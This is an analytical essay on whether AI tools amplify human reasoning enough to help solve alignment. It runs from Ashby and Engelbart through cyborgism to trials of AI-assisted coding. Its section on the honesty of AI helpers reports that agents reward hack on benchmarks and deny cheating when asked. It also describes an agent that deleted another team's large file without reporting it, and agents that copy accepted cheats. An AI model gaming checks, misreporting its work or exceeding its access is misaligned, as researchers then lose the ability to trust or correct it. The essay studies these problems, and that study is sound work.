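# Does AI-assisted human reasoning count as intelligence amplification for solving alignment?

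## What intelligence amplification means and how to test for it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. That case is hard because developers can check a weak system's work by reading it, but reading is a much less useful check when they can't follow the work. One response is to hand alignment research over to AI systems. Another is to use AI tools to improve human researchers' thinking, in the hope that people can then solve the problem themselves. The second approach has long been called intelligence amplification, which means using tools or other means to make people better at thinking while they still make the judgments.

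Almost any helpful software could be called intelligence amplification. Whether current AI assistance qualifies depends on the criteria, and the people who brought the idea into computing in the 1950s and 1960s did not all use the same ones.

### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

*Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956), begins with an analogy to muscle. The Romans could have tried to breed stronger slaves for heavy engineering, but the real advance came with Watt's steam engine. A workman in the 1950s had about a thousand horsepower at hand, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of a horsepower. Ashby noted that a machine that multiplied intelligence by the same ratio would let an ordinary person bring an IQ of a million to a problem.

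The analogy holds only if a machine can supply intelligence in quantity, and Ashby took intelligence to be selection. A child who doodles symbols for long enough will write down a correct trigonometric identity, along with many false ones. Learning mathematics gives the child the habit of leaving out the false ones. A small selection can also set off a much larger one. Someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green has selected one from two, which is one bit. The secretary who then looks up Green's number selects one entry from 50,000, which is about 15.6 bits.

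Ashby hoped to use this on social problems. People would name the conditions they wanted (fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, a family income of at least £500 a year), and a machine would search for a stable way of organising society that met them. A small device called the Homeostat already worked on this principle. It tried random settings of its circuits, out of about 300,000, until its four needles came to rest at the centre, and its designer had not foreseen which settings would work.

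Ashby's paper is an odd founding text for a field that wants people to keep making the judgments. The person supplies a goal and the machine does nearly all the selecting, which on Ashby's own account is nearly all the intelligent work. That is close to delegation, where the AI does the reasoning and the person accepts its result. The machine would also settle on any arrangement that met the three conditions, however bad it was in respects nobody had thought to list, which is a simple version of the alignment problem.

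In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a more modest role for the machine. He had kept a log of his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting data. In one case he had six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, no two of which used the same measure of noise. He spent several hours making them comparable, then a few seconds seeing what he needed to know. He was also somewhat embarrassed to find that he had chosen which problems to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

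Licklider's proposed division of labour follows from that log. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, and computers would do the routine work between decisions. He distinguished this from systems that were meant to be fully automatic but fell short, where people help the machine by doing whatever the engineers could not automate. A programmer who approves an AI's changes without understanding them is closer to that arrangement than to symbiosis. Licklider conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain eventually, and cited an estimate that would leave about 15 years for using the partnership, adding that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

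The broadest account came from the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He held that people in a modern society never think with the brain alone, so the unit to study is a human being together with language, artifacts (physical tools, including computers), methodology, and the training to use them. He shortened this to H-LAM/T. To show how much a single artifact can matter, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and clumsier, and he asked how record-keeping and long, careful argument would have developed in a civilisation that had no better pen. He also imagined a typewriter that could copy passages out of old drafts. Easier redrafting would let a writer put thoughts down in any order and sort them afterwards. That would make more complicated trains of thought manageable, which would make new working methods worth inventing.

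Engelbart's (1963) *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* describes the goal as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex situation, comprehend it and derive solutions. Ashby's machine could produce solutions without that comprehension.

### Whose thinking has to improve

Engelbart at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier" because he did not plan to increase people's native intelligence. He later accepted it by attributing the gain to the whole system: "What possesses the amplified intelligence is the resulting H-LAM/T system." The person within the system need not become smarter. But in the same report, Engelbart assumes that when the human makes the key decision on a hard problem, that decision will stem from the state of the person's own "mental structure", and that all the system's earlier activity is meant to prepare that structure.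 Unlike a typewriter, a tool that can produce the decision can make the system smarter without preparing the person's mental structure.

Philosophers have developed a version of the first statement. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that the mind can extend beyond the body. Their best-known case, which Philosophy Now's *The Notebook* quotes, concerns two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in their argument. The first is that outside devices, such as a calculator that someone always keeps clipped on and uses consistently, can be part of a person's mental processing. The second, which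 Gertler finds more contentious, is that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain.

The claim about processing is the relevant one for AI help. If a constantly used calculator is part of its owner's thinking, a constantly used AI system might be too. If so, the thinker is the researcher plus the AI, any improvement in their joint work is amplification, and testing the researcher without the AI is like testing Inga after a head injury.

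There are two reasons to hesitate before counting an AI system as part of its user's mind. First, Otto filled his notebook himself with things he had learned, whereas an AI system supplies conclusions its user has never held or examined. Second, Otto uses his notebook without checking it, but in alignment research the trustworthiness of AI systems is in question, and a thinker partly composed of such a system is badly placed to judge it. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about where minds end, it would still matter a good deal how much of the checking the human part can do.

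A stricter standard counts only a change in the person as intelligence amplification. It goes further than *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, 2017), which distinguishes two kinds of tool. Some tools, such as calculators, take over a piece of thinking and return an answer. Others, such as spreadsheets and Photoshop, change the operations and representations with which people think. Practised Photoshop users, for example, have thoughts about layers and clone stamps that nobody could have had before. Carter and Nielsen accept that outsourcing thought is important, but they regard transforming it as the deeper kind of augmentation.

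Even under that rule, it is unclear whether the change must last once the tool is gone. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* describes "complementary" artifacts, such as the abacus and Arabic numerals, which people can internalise to think better unaided. A spreadsheet may transform an accountant's thinking but leave little skill that works without it. An accountant who loses the spreadsheet may still see a business as linked cells but be unable to work out next year's budget by hand.

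### Four tests

The rival views of where a mind ends point to different measurements, which researchers can take even though no experiment will decide between the views. Let H be a person's score alone, A the AI's score alone, T their score together, and H₂ the person's score alone after a period of using the AI. The last column applies the tests to an invented case in which, out of 100 yes-or-no judgments, the person gets 60 right, the AI 80, the two together 75, and the person afterwards, without the AI, 55.

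| Test | Formula | Passes if | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | T − H | above 0 | 75 − 60 = +15, pass |
| Complementarity | T − max(H, A) | above 0 | 75 − 80 = −5, fail |
| Retained ability | H₂ − H | 0 or above | 55 − 60 = −5, fail |
| Independence across users | S − e₁e₂ | no higher than for users without AI | needs a second user |

Most people who say that AI helps them mean uplift. Uplift is also the easiest test to pass, because copying from a better source is enough. The person in our invented example could have reached 80 by accepting every answer without reading it.

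Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. The AI in the example gets 20 of its 100 judgments wrong. Each time the person overrules it, they either correct one of those 20 errors or spoil one of the 80 right answers, so someone who corrects 5 and spoils 10 ends with 75 right. To pass the test, the person has to correct more answers than they spoil. That takes some ability to tell when the AI is wrong, which is the ability people most need to supervise AI systems. Someone who fails may still be well worth including if they spoil ten trivial answers but correct one disastrous one, because the formula counts every error equally.

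Retained ability is how well someone performs without AI after a period of using it. The before-and-after difference can make the AI's effect look better than it is, because people usually improve with practice. If a comparison group that worked without AI for the same period had risen from 60 to 65, the loss from using AI in the example would be ten points, not five. The test matters for alignment because there will be times when researchers should not trust the AI, and their own judgment has to be good enough then. A believer in the extended mind may dismiss the test if the AI is always available, but this reason applies even then.

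The fourth test measures whether people who use AI share more mistakes than people who don't. Here e₁ and e₂ are two AI users' error rates, and S is the share of questions that both get wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, S would be about e₁ × e₂, so two users who each miss 25 questions in 100 would miss about 6 of the same questions. People without AI also tend to miss the same hard questions, so the excess of S over e₁ × e₂ among AI users has to be compared with the excess among people without AI, not with zero. Shared mistakes matter because a field finds its errors mostly through people who did not make them. The formula covers only wrong answers, so other measures are needed to detect whether people are trying a narrower range of ideas and methods.

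Small samples can mislead on every one of these. Chance alone moves a score out of 100 by four or five points, so the two five-point failures in the table would be weak evidence if they came from a real experiment of that size.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes a similar set of four measures. The Cognitive Amplification Index is the complementarity test written as a fraction, (T − max(H, A)) / max(H, A). The Human Cognitive Drift Rate is the retained-ability test divided by the time elapsed. The Dependency Ratio is D = A / T, and the Human Reliance Index is 1 − D. The invented case has an amplification index of about −0.06, a dependency ratio of about 1.07 and a negative drift rate. Di Santi and Florida call something amplification only if the pair outperforms both the person and the AI alone and the person's unaided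 skill holds up, so the case also fails both of their conditions. None of the four measures is calculated across users.

When the AI alone outscores the person alone, the dependency ratio D adds no information to the amplification index, because the index equals 1/D − 1. The ratio also automatically penalises strong AI systems. Scores such as accuracy cannot exceed 1, so D can never be lower than A, the AI's score alone. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, even a perfect pair gets a D of 0.9, which falls in the 0.8 to 1.0 band that Di Santi and Florida label "AI-dominated". In their example, the person scores 0.70, the AI 0.80 and the pair 0.92. This is real complementarity, with an amplification index of 0.15, but the pair's D of 0.87 still falls in that band.

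Di Santi and Florida tested the measures on simulated agents, not people. In the first version of the simulation, none of the 2,640 parameter combinations produced amplification, because the model made an agent's assisted output roughly equal to the AI's own, so the pair could not beat the AI. After they added a term that let human skill contribute to the assisted output, 556 of 1,215 runs showed amplification, though none did when the AI's reliability was 0.9. They rightly present this as a check on how the measures behave. It also illustrates that preserving a person's skill doesn't help the partnership if their way of working with the AI never uses it.

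### Judgments that nobody can mark

All of these formulas require someone to score the answers. That is easy for a verifiable task, meaning one whose answer people can check reliably and with little effort, such as writing a formal proof or code with good tests. But much of research depends on judgment in choosing problems, weighing evidence and deciding what a result shows, and these decisions seldom have an answer key. Nobody can count how many of 100 research directions were right, at least not until years later. Every result from the four tests therefore leaves open whether the gain extends to judgment on tasks that are not verifiable.

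The early writers described the division in different terms. Licklider wanted computers to help with the "formulative" parts of a problem, where the hard part is finding the question. Engelbart used the term "executive capability" for the planning, selecting and supervising a person does to decide which of their other skills to use, and when. Neither assumed that faster clerical work alone would improve this kind of thinking.

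Easier analysis might help indirectly. If Licklider was right that he chose his problems by whether the clerical work was feasible, then making analysis easier frees a researcher to attempt more important problems. It also lets a researcher with poor judgment attempt far more unimportant ones, and a count of finished analyses would not distinguish the two cases.

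## The case for and against amplification as a route to alignment

People who recommend AI tools as a route to alignment are relying on something like five premises:

1. AI help improves research judgment as well as output.
2. The improvement reaches questions whose answers nobody can check.
3. The AI is honest enough to rely on.
4. Safety work gains at least as much from the tools as work on capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful.
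5. People still add something once AI outperforms them.

Each of these can hold to varying degrees. Tools that improve judgment slightly, or that help for only a few years, might still be worth having, and some proponents hope only for that.

### Amplification and its neighbours

The strategy is most closely associated with the name cyborgism. In *Cyborgism*, NicholasKees and janus (2023) proposed it as an alternative to OpenAI's plan at the time, in which language models would do most of the alignment research and people would mostly oversee them. Their "cyborg" is a person who operates a language model through special tools and does all the steering. They had in mind base models, which are trained only to predict how a text continues, not to act as assistants. Base models wander off the subject and lose track of long arguments. NicholasKees and janus wanted to leave these tendencies in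 place. The person would set the purpose and keep the work grounded in reality, while the model would contribute a wide range of unexpected ideas. Their example of a tool is Loom, which displays a model's continuations as a branching tree. The user reads several, cuts off the bad branches and asks for more text from any point that looks promising.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has a wider aim that it calls "AI for epistemics". It wants AI that gives more accurate answers and tools that help people work out what is true. The Future of Life Foundation has backed a similar programme called "AI for human reasoning".

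Automated alignment research is a different plan, in which AI systems do the research and people review it. Its best-known defender is Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Leike argues that people don't need to be able to do the research themselves, because checking work is generally easier than producing it. For example, a referee may need only hours to review a paper that took months to write.

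In practice the two plans overlap. Someone has to check the automated research, and if the checkers need AI help (known as scalable oversight), Leike's plan depends on amplifying them. Some people favour both plans. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt (2025) include automated alignment research, forecasting tools and AI for philosophy among the AI applications they most want to speed up.

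The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a similarly named method for training AI, *iterated amplification*. A person splits a question that is too hard to answer alone into easier ones, puts those to several copies of a weak AI system and combines the replies. Developers then train a new system to give the combined answer directly. The person repeats the process for many rounds, each time using copies of the newest system, which can handle harder sub-questions. This produces a more capable AI, but the person may think no better than before. It is doubtful that hard questions split up so neatly or that the errors stay small. If a conclusion depends on 20 sub-answers, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, and mistakes go uncorrected, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36 per cent.

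Others would leave AI out of it and make researchers themselves more intelligent by biological means.

| Plan | Who does most of the reasoning | The person's part | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification with AI tools | Person and AI | Chooses questions and judges results | Output rises but judgment doesn't |
| Automated alignment research | AI | Reviews the work | Reviewers accept work that is wrong |
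| Iterated amplification | AI, after training on joint answers | Splits up questions during training | Questions don't split, or errors build up |
| Biological enhancement | Person | All of it | It arrives too late |

### Better judgment or more output

NicholasKees and janus concede that much of the evidence for cyborgism is anecdotal. They also say that speeding up what researchers already do would have limited benefits. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, helps explain why. If a share *p* of a job is done *s* times as fast, the whole job is done 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Licklider logged his work and found that about 85 per cent of his thinking time went into getting ready to think. An AI that did all of that instantly would make him 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7, times as fast, and his own thinking would then limit any further speedup. He would also face nearly seven times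 as many decisions a week with the same judgment as before.

The hope in *Cyborgism* rests on kinds of thinking that people could not do before. A researcher who has spent a month on a problem can't easily look at it afresh, but a language model starts from whatever text it receives, so the researcher can use it to find a new approach. A model might also restate a formal argument in terms that someone with less mathematics can follow, so that people from different schools of thought could use each other's work. Either would plausibly improve judgment, since people often judge badly because they miss a consideration that someone else would have noticed.

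The post closes with a testimony by janus, who discovered GPT-3 in 2020 through the text game AI Dungeon and was soon spending hours a day with it. The testimony is good evidence that a person can become very skilled at steering a language model. It does not establish that the person also becomes a better judge of alignment proposals, because people are poor at assessing that kind of improvement in themselves.

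Advocates of AI for human reasoning think people should ask which parts of human reasoning work poorly and what software would help, rather than getting stuck on what they can usefully get an AI to do. In one of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a research group could keep its beliefs in a database, and an AI could trace the effect of each new finding through it and flag places where the group's strategy may need a rethink. The group would still decide what to do, but it would be less likely to spend months on a plan whose main assumption had already failed.

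No tool can make a group want to hear the truth. *AI for epistemics*, an essay on how AI could change the way people form beliefs, suggests that improving collective reasoning may depend mostly on motivating more people to try to understand things accurately more of the time. Some of the interest in amplification has also moved towards groups. Nicholas Kees Dupuis, who wrote *Cyborgism* with janus, has since co-founded Mosaic Labs, which is developing a discussion platform to improve how groups reason.

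The premise that AI improves human judgment can be tested on questions with known answers. Lukas Finnveden (2024), in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, suggests measuring whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a topic after discussing related topics with an AI. This tests judgment more directly than counting papers does, because people can't simply repeat the AI's answers to questions they haven't discussed with it.

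### Questions nobody can check

Researchers can answer some alignment questions with safe experiments. For example, they can plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether a detection method finds it. But nobody can safely test whether a training method will still work on a system far more capable than the people overseeing it.

AI's abilities are uneven in the same way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has progressed rapidly on those tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether frontier agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

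That result concerns AI working by itself, and a person might steer an agent past its weaknesses. It is even mildly encouraging for amplification, because the experts could tell that the papers were bad, so human judgment could still add something on these tasks. Equally bad papers that the experts accepted would be more worrying.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives a reason to expect such papers. Developers need some signal of what "good" means to make a tool very good. Code can be tested, and forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. With conceptual research, it is hard to say what makes a clarification "actually clarifying rather than just satisfying", and people are poor judges of the difference at the time. If developers train an AI on what people find helpful, they may get one that is very good at persuading people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the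 tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it. Forethought considers conceptual research the most worrying application for this reason, and forecasting one of the easier ones.

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth puts this difficulty at the centre of his account of how things go wrong. It criticises AI control, which tries to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be working against their developers. Wentworth argues that most of the danger comes from later, superintelligent systems, so earlier systems matter for whether they help solve alignment for their successors. He thinks the likely failure is "slop", research that looks right but isn't. In his scenario, the company adopts the supposed solution, lets the AI go on improving itself, and discovers the mistake too late or never.

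The natural reply is Leike's principle that checking work is easier than producing it. Companies can also test their systems on problems whose answers can be checked, and an AI that solves long-standing puzzles in physics can evidently produce more than slop. But the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe is a reason to doubt that skill on these problems carries over to problems whose answers can't be checked.

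How much easier it is to check research than to do it also depends on the kind of mistake. A false step in a proof is on the page, where a reader can find it. But if an alignment proposal fails because its author overlooked a way for the AI to get around it, the reviewer has to think of what the author missed, which is close to doing the research. Amplification has some advantage over automated research here, because a researcher who has worked through the problem is more likely to notice such a gap than one who reads only the finished proposal. The advantage shrinks if the AI supplied most of the considerations.

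Finnveden proposes making partial progress through experiments on which kinds of argument, and which ways of breaking a question down, lead people towards the truth in areas that are hard to verify. Researchers can run these experiments using questions whose answers they know but the participants don't. Finnveden warns that procedures that work in technical subjects may not work in fuzzier, more political ones.

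In the comments on *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the writer Wei Dai argues that high justified confidence would require solving "metaphilosophy", roughly an understanding of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well. Forethought's side replied that they were aiming for things that help at the margin, and that some luck would still be needed. They knew of no course of action that would predictably produce high confidence, and they thought even solving metaphilosophy might not be enough, because people might not care about doing philosophy well. Dai then worried that the head of an AI company could read such an article and conclude that the problem was under control. Both positions seem reasonable to me within limits, but only Forethought's more modest one leaves amplification as a usable plan in the near future.

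### Whether the helper is honest

To address the problem of dishonest AI, NicholasKees and janus proposed avoiding AI systems with aims of their own. They wrote that an agent's preferences are nearly always hidden inside a neural network, where they steer the joint thinking in ways the person doesn't understand. A base model only predicts text. Most people who use AI for research today use agents, so they could adopt this proposal only by giving up a great deal of capability.

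Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes figures on how often such agents reward hack, which means satisfying the check on a task without doing what the task was for. Its benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

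| Agent | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide; the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Even so, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. In 200 runs like these, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat once or twice and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 126 times, so a researcher's choice of model matters a lot.

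A low cheating rate on one benchmark does not guarantee low rates elsewhere. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which covers 17 experiments with six frontier models, reports that 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Each model may have cheated only rarely. The denials matter more for amplification, because asking a model whether it did the work properly is the easiest check a researcher has.

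Using several agents doesn't solve this by itself. Vaid found that 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, including agents that rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. The effect carried over to new tasks, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. If a researcher asks five agents for an opinion and lets them read each other's work, the result may be much closer to one independent opinion than to five.

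All of these tests use tasks on which the experimenters could recognise cheating. In conceptual research, the only check on an AI's work is often the researcher's approval, so the equivalent of cheating is an argument that persuades without being sound, and benchmarks of this kind would not detect it. Gray Swan's separate test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is more relevant. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 per cent on it. Forethought adds that a tool can systematically mislead people without seeking power, and that an AI that did seek power could deceive people only on questions where nobody could check its answers. Widely used tools might also keep recommending themselves, which would make misplaced trust hard to undo.

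How honest an AI assistant needs to be depends on its task. If a researcher asks an AI to find flaws in a proposal, they can often confirm any flaw it reports, whatever its motives. But a report of no flaws is informative only if the AI was both able and willing to find them. A researcher who relies only on flaws they can confirm can therefore get useful help from an AI they don't trust, but they can't rely on its assurance that a proposal is sound. A company under pressure to release a system will most want that assurance about a finished proposal.

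### Which research gains more

*Cyborgism* identifies dual use, the risk that capabilities researchers would adopt the same tools, as the weakest part of its own plan. NicholasKees and janus suggest refraining from public demonstrations and avoiding ready-to-use tools, but they accept that such barriers will probably work best for the least useful methods. They also point out that a record of how a skilled person steers a model is good training data for a model that steers itself, and that people will always be tempted to use it.

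"At least as much" is also a weak condition, because equal speed-ups let alignment finish first only if it is already ahead. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment needs six more years of work and dangerous capabilities need five. If AI tools double the speed of both, alignment takes three years and capabilities two and a half, so alignment still arrives second. In general, if *Wₐ* and *W꜀* are the years of work remaining in alignment and capabilities, and *sₐ* and *s꜀* are the speed-ups, alignment comes first only if *sₐ*/*s꜀* is greater than *Wₐ*/*W꜀*. In the example, alignment's speed-up must be more than 1.2 times that of capabilities. Doubling both speeds also halves the time left for things that AI may not accelerate much, such as passing a law.

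Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also base their case on which technologies arrive first. They accept that the market will eventually produce most useful applications, but think people could bring particular ones forward by months, or in some cases years. When progress is rapid, they argue, a few months could decide whether a protective tool arrives before the danger it addresses. People can speed up these applications without anyone's permission, by collecting training data or building ways to grade performance, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may take wide agreement. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt thought that around 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on speeding up such applications.

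For this to work, it has to be possible to speed up one kind of research without the other. Finnveden separates *understanding* (forecasting, policy, strategy, philosophy) from *building* (coding, AI development, robotics). Building tends to have better feedback and more precise mathematical models, and it divides more easily into specialised parts. Understanding draws on messy evidence from many fields and is more exposed to political bias. Finnveden suspects, but is not confident, that favouring understanding would reduce risk, and thinks these differences could allow tools that help with one more than the other. But the same differences also suggest that AI will get good at building first. Forethought itself attributes much of the success of coding agents to how easy it is to find out whether code works. Much of alignment research, which *Cyborgism* describes as wordy, philosophical and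 often out of contact with reality, is closer to understanding, where AI would probably be slower to help.

One reader of *AI for AI for Epistemics* objects that an AI that reasons better about alignment will also reason better about capabilities, because working out what the problem is and what follows from the evidence is much of the difficulty in any research. The same reader doubts that the trade-off is as bad as one for one. Abram Demski (2025) is more hopeful about this overlap, arguing in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that if Wentworth is right that the main danger is plausible but wrong research, then making AI less prone to produce it is in the interest of both fields.

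A commenter on Demski's post asked, in response to Wentworth's story, why an AI whose safety ideas sound good but don't work would have better ideas for improving itself. Its ideas probably needn't be better, because capabilities researchers can more easily test them and discard the bad ones. Suppose an AI produces 100 ideas for each field, and ten in each are good. The capabilities team can try all 100 and keep the ten that raise performance. The alignment team can't run the decisive trial, so it judges the ideas by argument. If it finds 30 convincing, including all ten good ones, two-thirds of what it adopts is wrong. This difference in testing is the best reason I know of to expect AI help to favour capabilities by default. That reason would weaken if alignment researchers found more ways to test their ideas.

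### What people add once AI outperforms them

A person who works with a much better AI can easily make the results worse, as the test for complementarity shows, and a company that waits for human decisions will be slower than one that doesn't. *Cyborgism* uses a missile to illustrate the pressure to give AI more autonomy. The missile's designer can improve its shape and aim but can't predict the wind, and past a certain point the only way to make the missile more accurate is to let it steer itself. NicholasKees and janus wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of AI before autonomous systems took over. Their plan requires human involvement to be useful only for a while, and they don't claim it will be useful indefinitely.

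Even for cyborgism, readers have challenged the claim that only the human steers. If a Loom user picks one of five continuations at each step, each choice contributes about 2.3 bits of selection by Ashby's measure, far less than the model contributes in choosing the words. Twenty such choices in a row select one path from about 95 trillion. But the model wrote every path, so a user who adds no text of their own can't reach an idea that the model never proposes.

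People might still be useful as a second opinion. If an AI misses 5 of every 100 serious flaws in alignment proposals, a person misses 40, and their misses are unrelated, only 2 flaws in 100 get past both. The person catches 3 of the 5 flaws the AI misses, despite missing eight times as many overall, though they also raise some false alarms. This benefit depends on the person reaching their own view. If the AI has persuaded them to overlook the same flaws it misses, all 5 get through. A researcher who thinks with an AI all day is therefore a worse candidate for this job than one who doesn't, which is a problem for a strategy of integrating people and AI as closely as possible.

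People may also lose the habit of thinking. Finnveden notes that once AI systems make all the decisions that a person's power depends on, that person has less reason to hold sensible beliefs.

Biological enhancement would deal with this by making people themselves more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, and Nate Soares want governments to stop the development of more powerful AI, and regard more intelligent humans as a better hope for solving alignment than AI assistance. Enhanced people would keep their gains without any tool, and nobody would have to decide whether to trust the AI. But they could also work on AI capabilities, and a society that relied on them to solve alignment would still depend on minds it can't fully check. Yudkowsky's critics have compared this with leaving alignment to future AI systems, and point out that developers can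 test and restrict an AI in ways that nobody would accept for a human being. However, people have long experience of human motives and almost none of AI's.

The larger obstacle is time, since a child whose parents used embryo selection in 2026 would be unlikely to do independent research before about 2050, and methods that might work on adults remain speculative. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares pair the idea with a halt to AI development, and people who don't expect a halt tend to settle for software that assists human reasoning.

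## Randomized trials in programming and machine-learning research

Uplift is the easiest of the four tests to pass, and programming is a convenient place to apply it because researchers can time the work, and software tests and reviewers catch much of the bad code. Alignment researchers write a lot of code, so faster programming would speed up part of their work even if it didn't improve their judgment.

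Comparing people who use AI with people who don't isn't enough to measure AI's effect. Someone who uses AI for one job and not for another has probably chosen the job that suited AI, and the two jobs might have taken different amounts of time anyway. A randomized trial assigns permission to use AI at random, either by person or by task. With enough people or tasks, the two groups should then differ only in whether AI was allowed.

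### The first trials

Early results were encouraging. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), which reviews this work, reports a 56 per cent productivity gain among programmers who built a simple web server with AI help. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those with AI completed 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 Google engineers on a complex task typical of a large company. They estimated that AI cut the time by about 21 per cent, though with a wide margin of error.

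Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, doubted that such figures carry over to ordinary work. The web server was a very basic exercise, probably similar to much of the AI's training data. Counts of finished work can rise without anyone getting more done, for example when a programmer splits one job into two or writes longer code that does the same thing.

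### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their own projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged about 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks in their project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If they could, they were free to use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Otherwise, they could not use any generative AI. Another developer on the project usually reviewed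 the finished work, and the developer who did the work logged the hours it had taken, including time spent on any changes the reviewer asked for.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. METR defined the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1,

so a negative S would mean that AI saved time. The raw figure was +34 per cent. By the developers' own forecasts, however, chance had given the AI group slightly harder tasks. After correcting for that, Becker and colleagues put the slowdown at 19 per cent. The confidence interval, which METR (2026) gives in its report on a follow-up trial, runs from 2 to 39 per cent more time.

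Nobody had predicted a slowdown. The table converts each forecast and estimate into minutes, for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI | Time for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less time | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less time | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less time | 46 minutes |
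| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less time | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more time | 71 minutes |

The last two rows both rest on what the developers reported. Their logged hours showed a slowdown, but their overall impression was that AI had sped them up by about the same amount. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, even though they got the direction of the AI's effect wrong.

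### Why AI slowed them down, and why they didn't notice

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers expected too much of the AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They already knew their code very well, and AI slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complicated. The AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up over years on a project. It was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

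Screen recordings are consistent with this. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. Writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output took more time than they saved.

The AI-assisted work was slower but does not seem to have been better. Becker and colleagues judged the quality of the submitted code to be similar with and without AI, and developers spent about as long addressing reviewers' requests. The AI-assisted tasks produced 47 per cent more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so a study that measured productivity by lines of code could have reported a large gain from the same 246 tasks.

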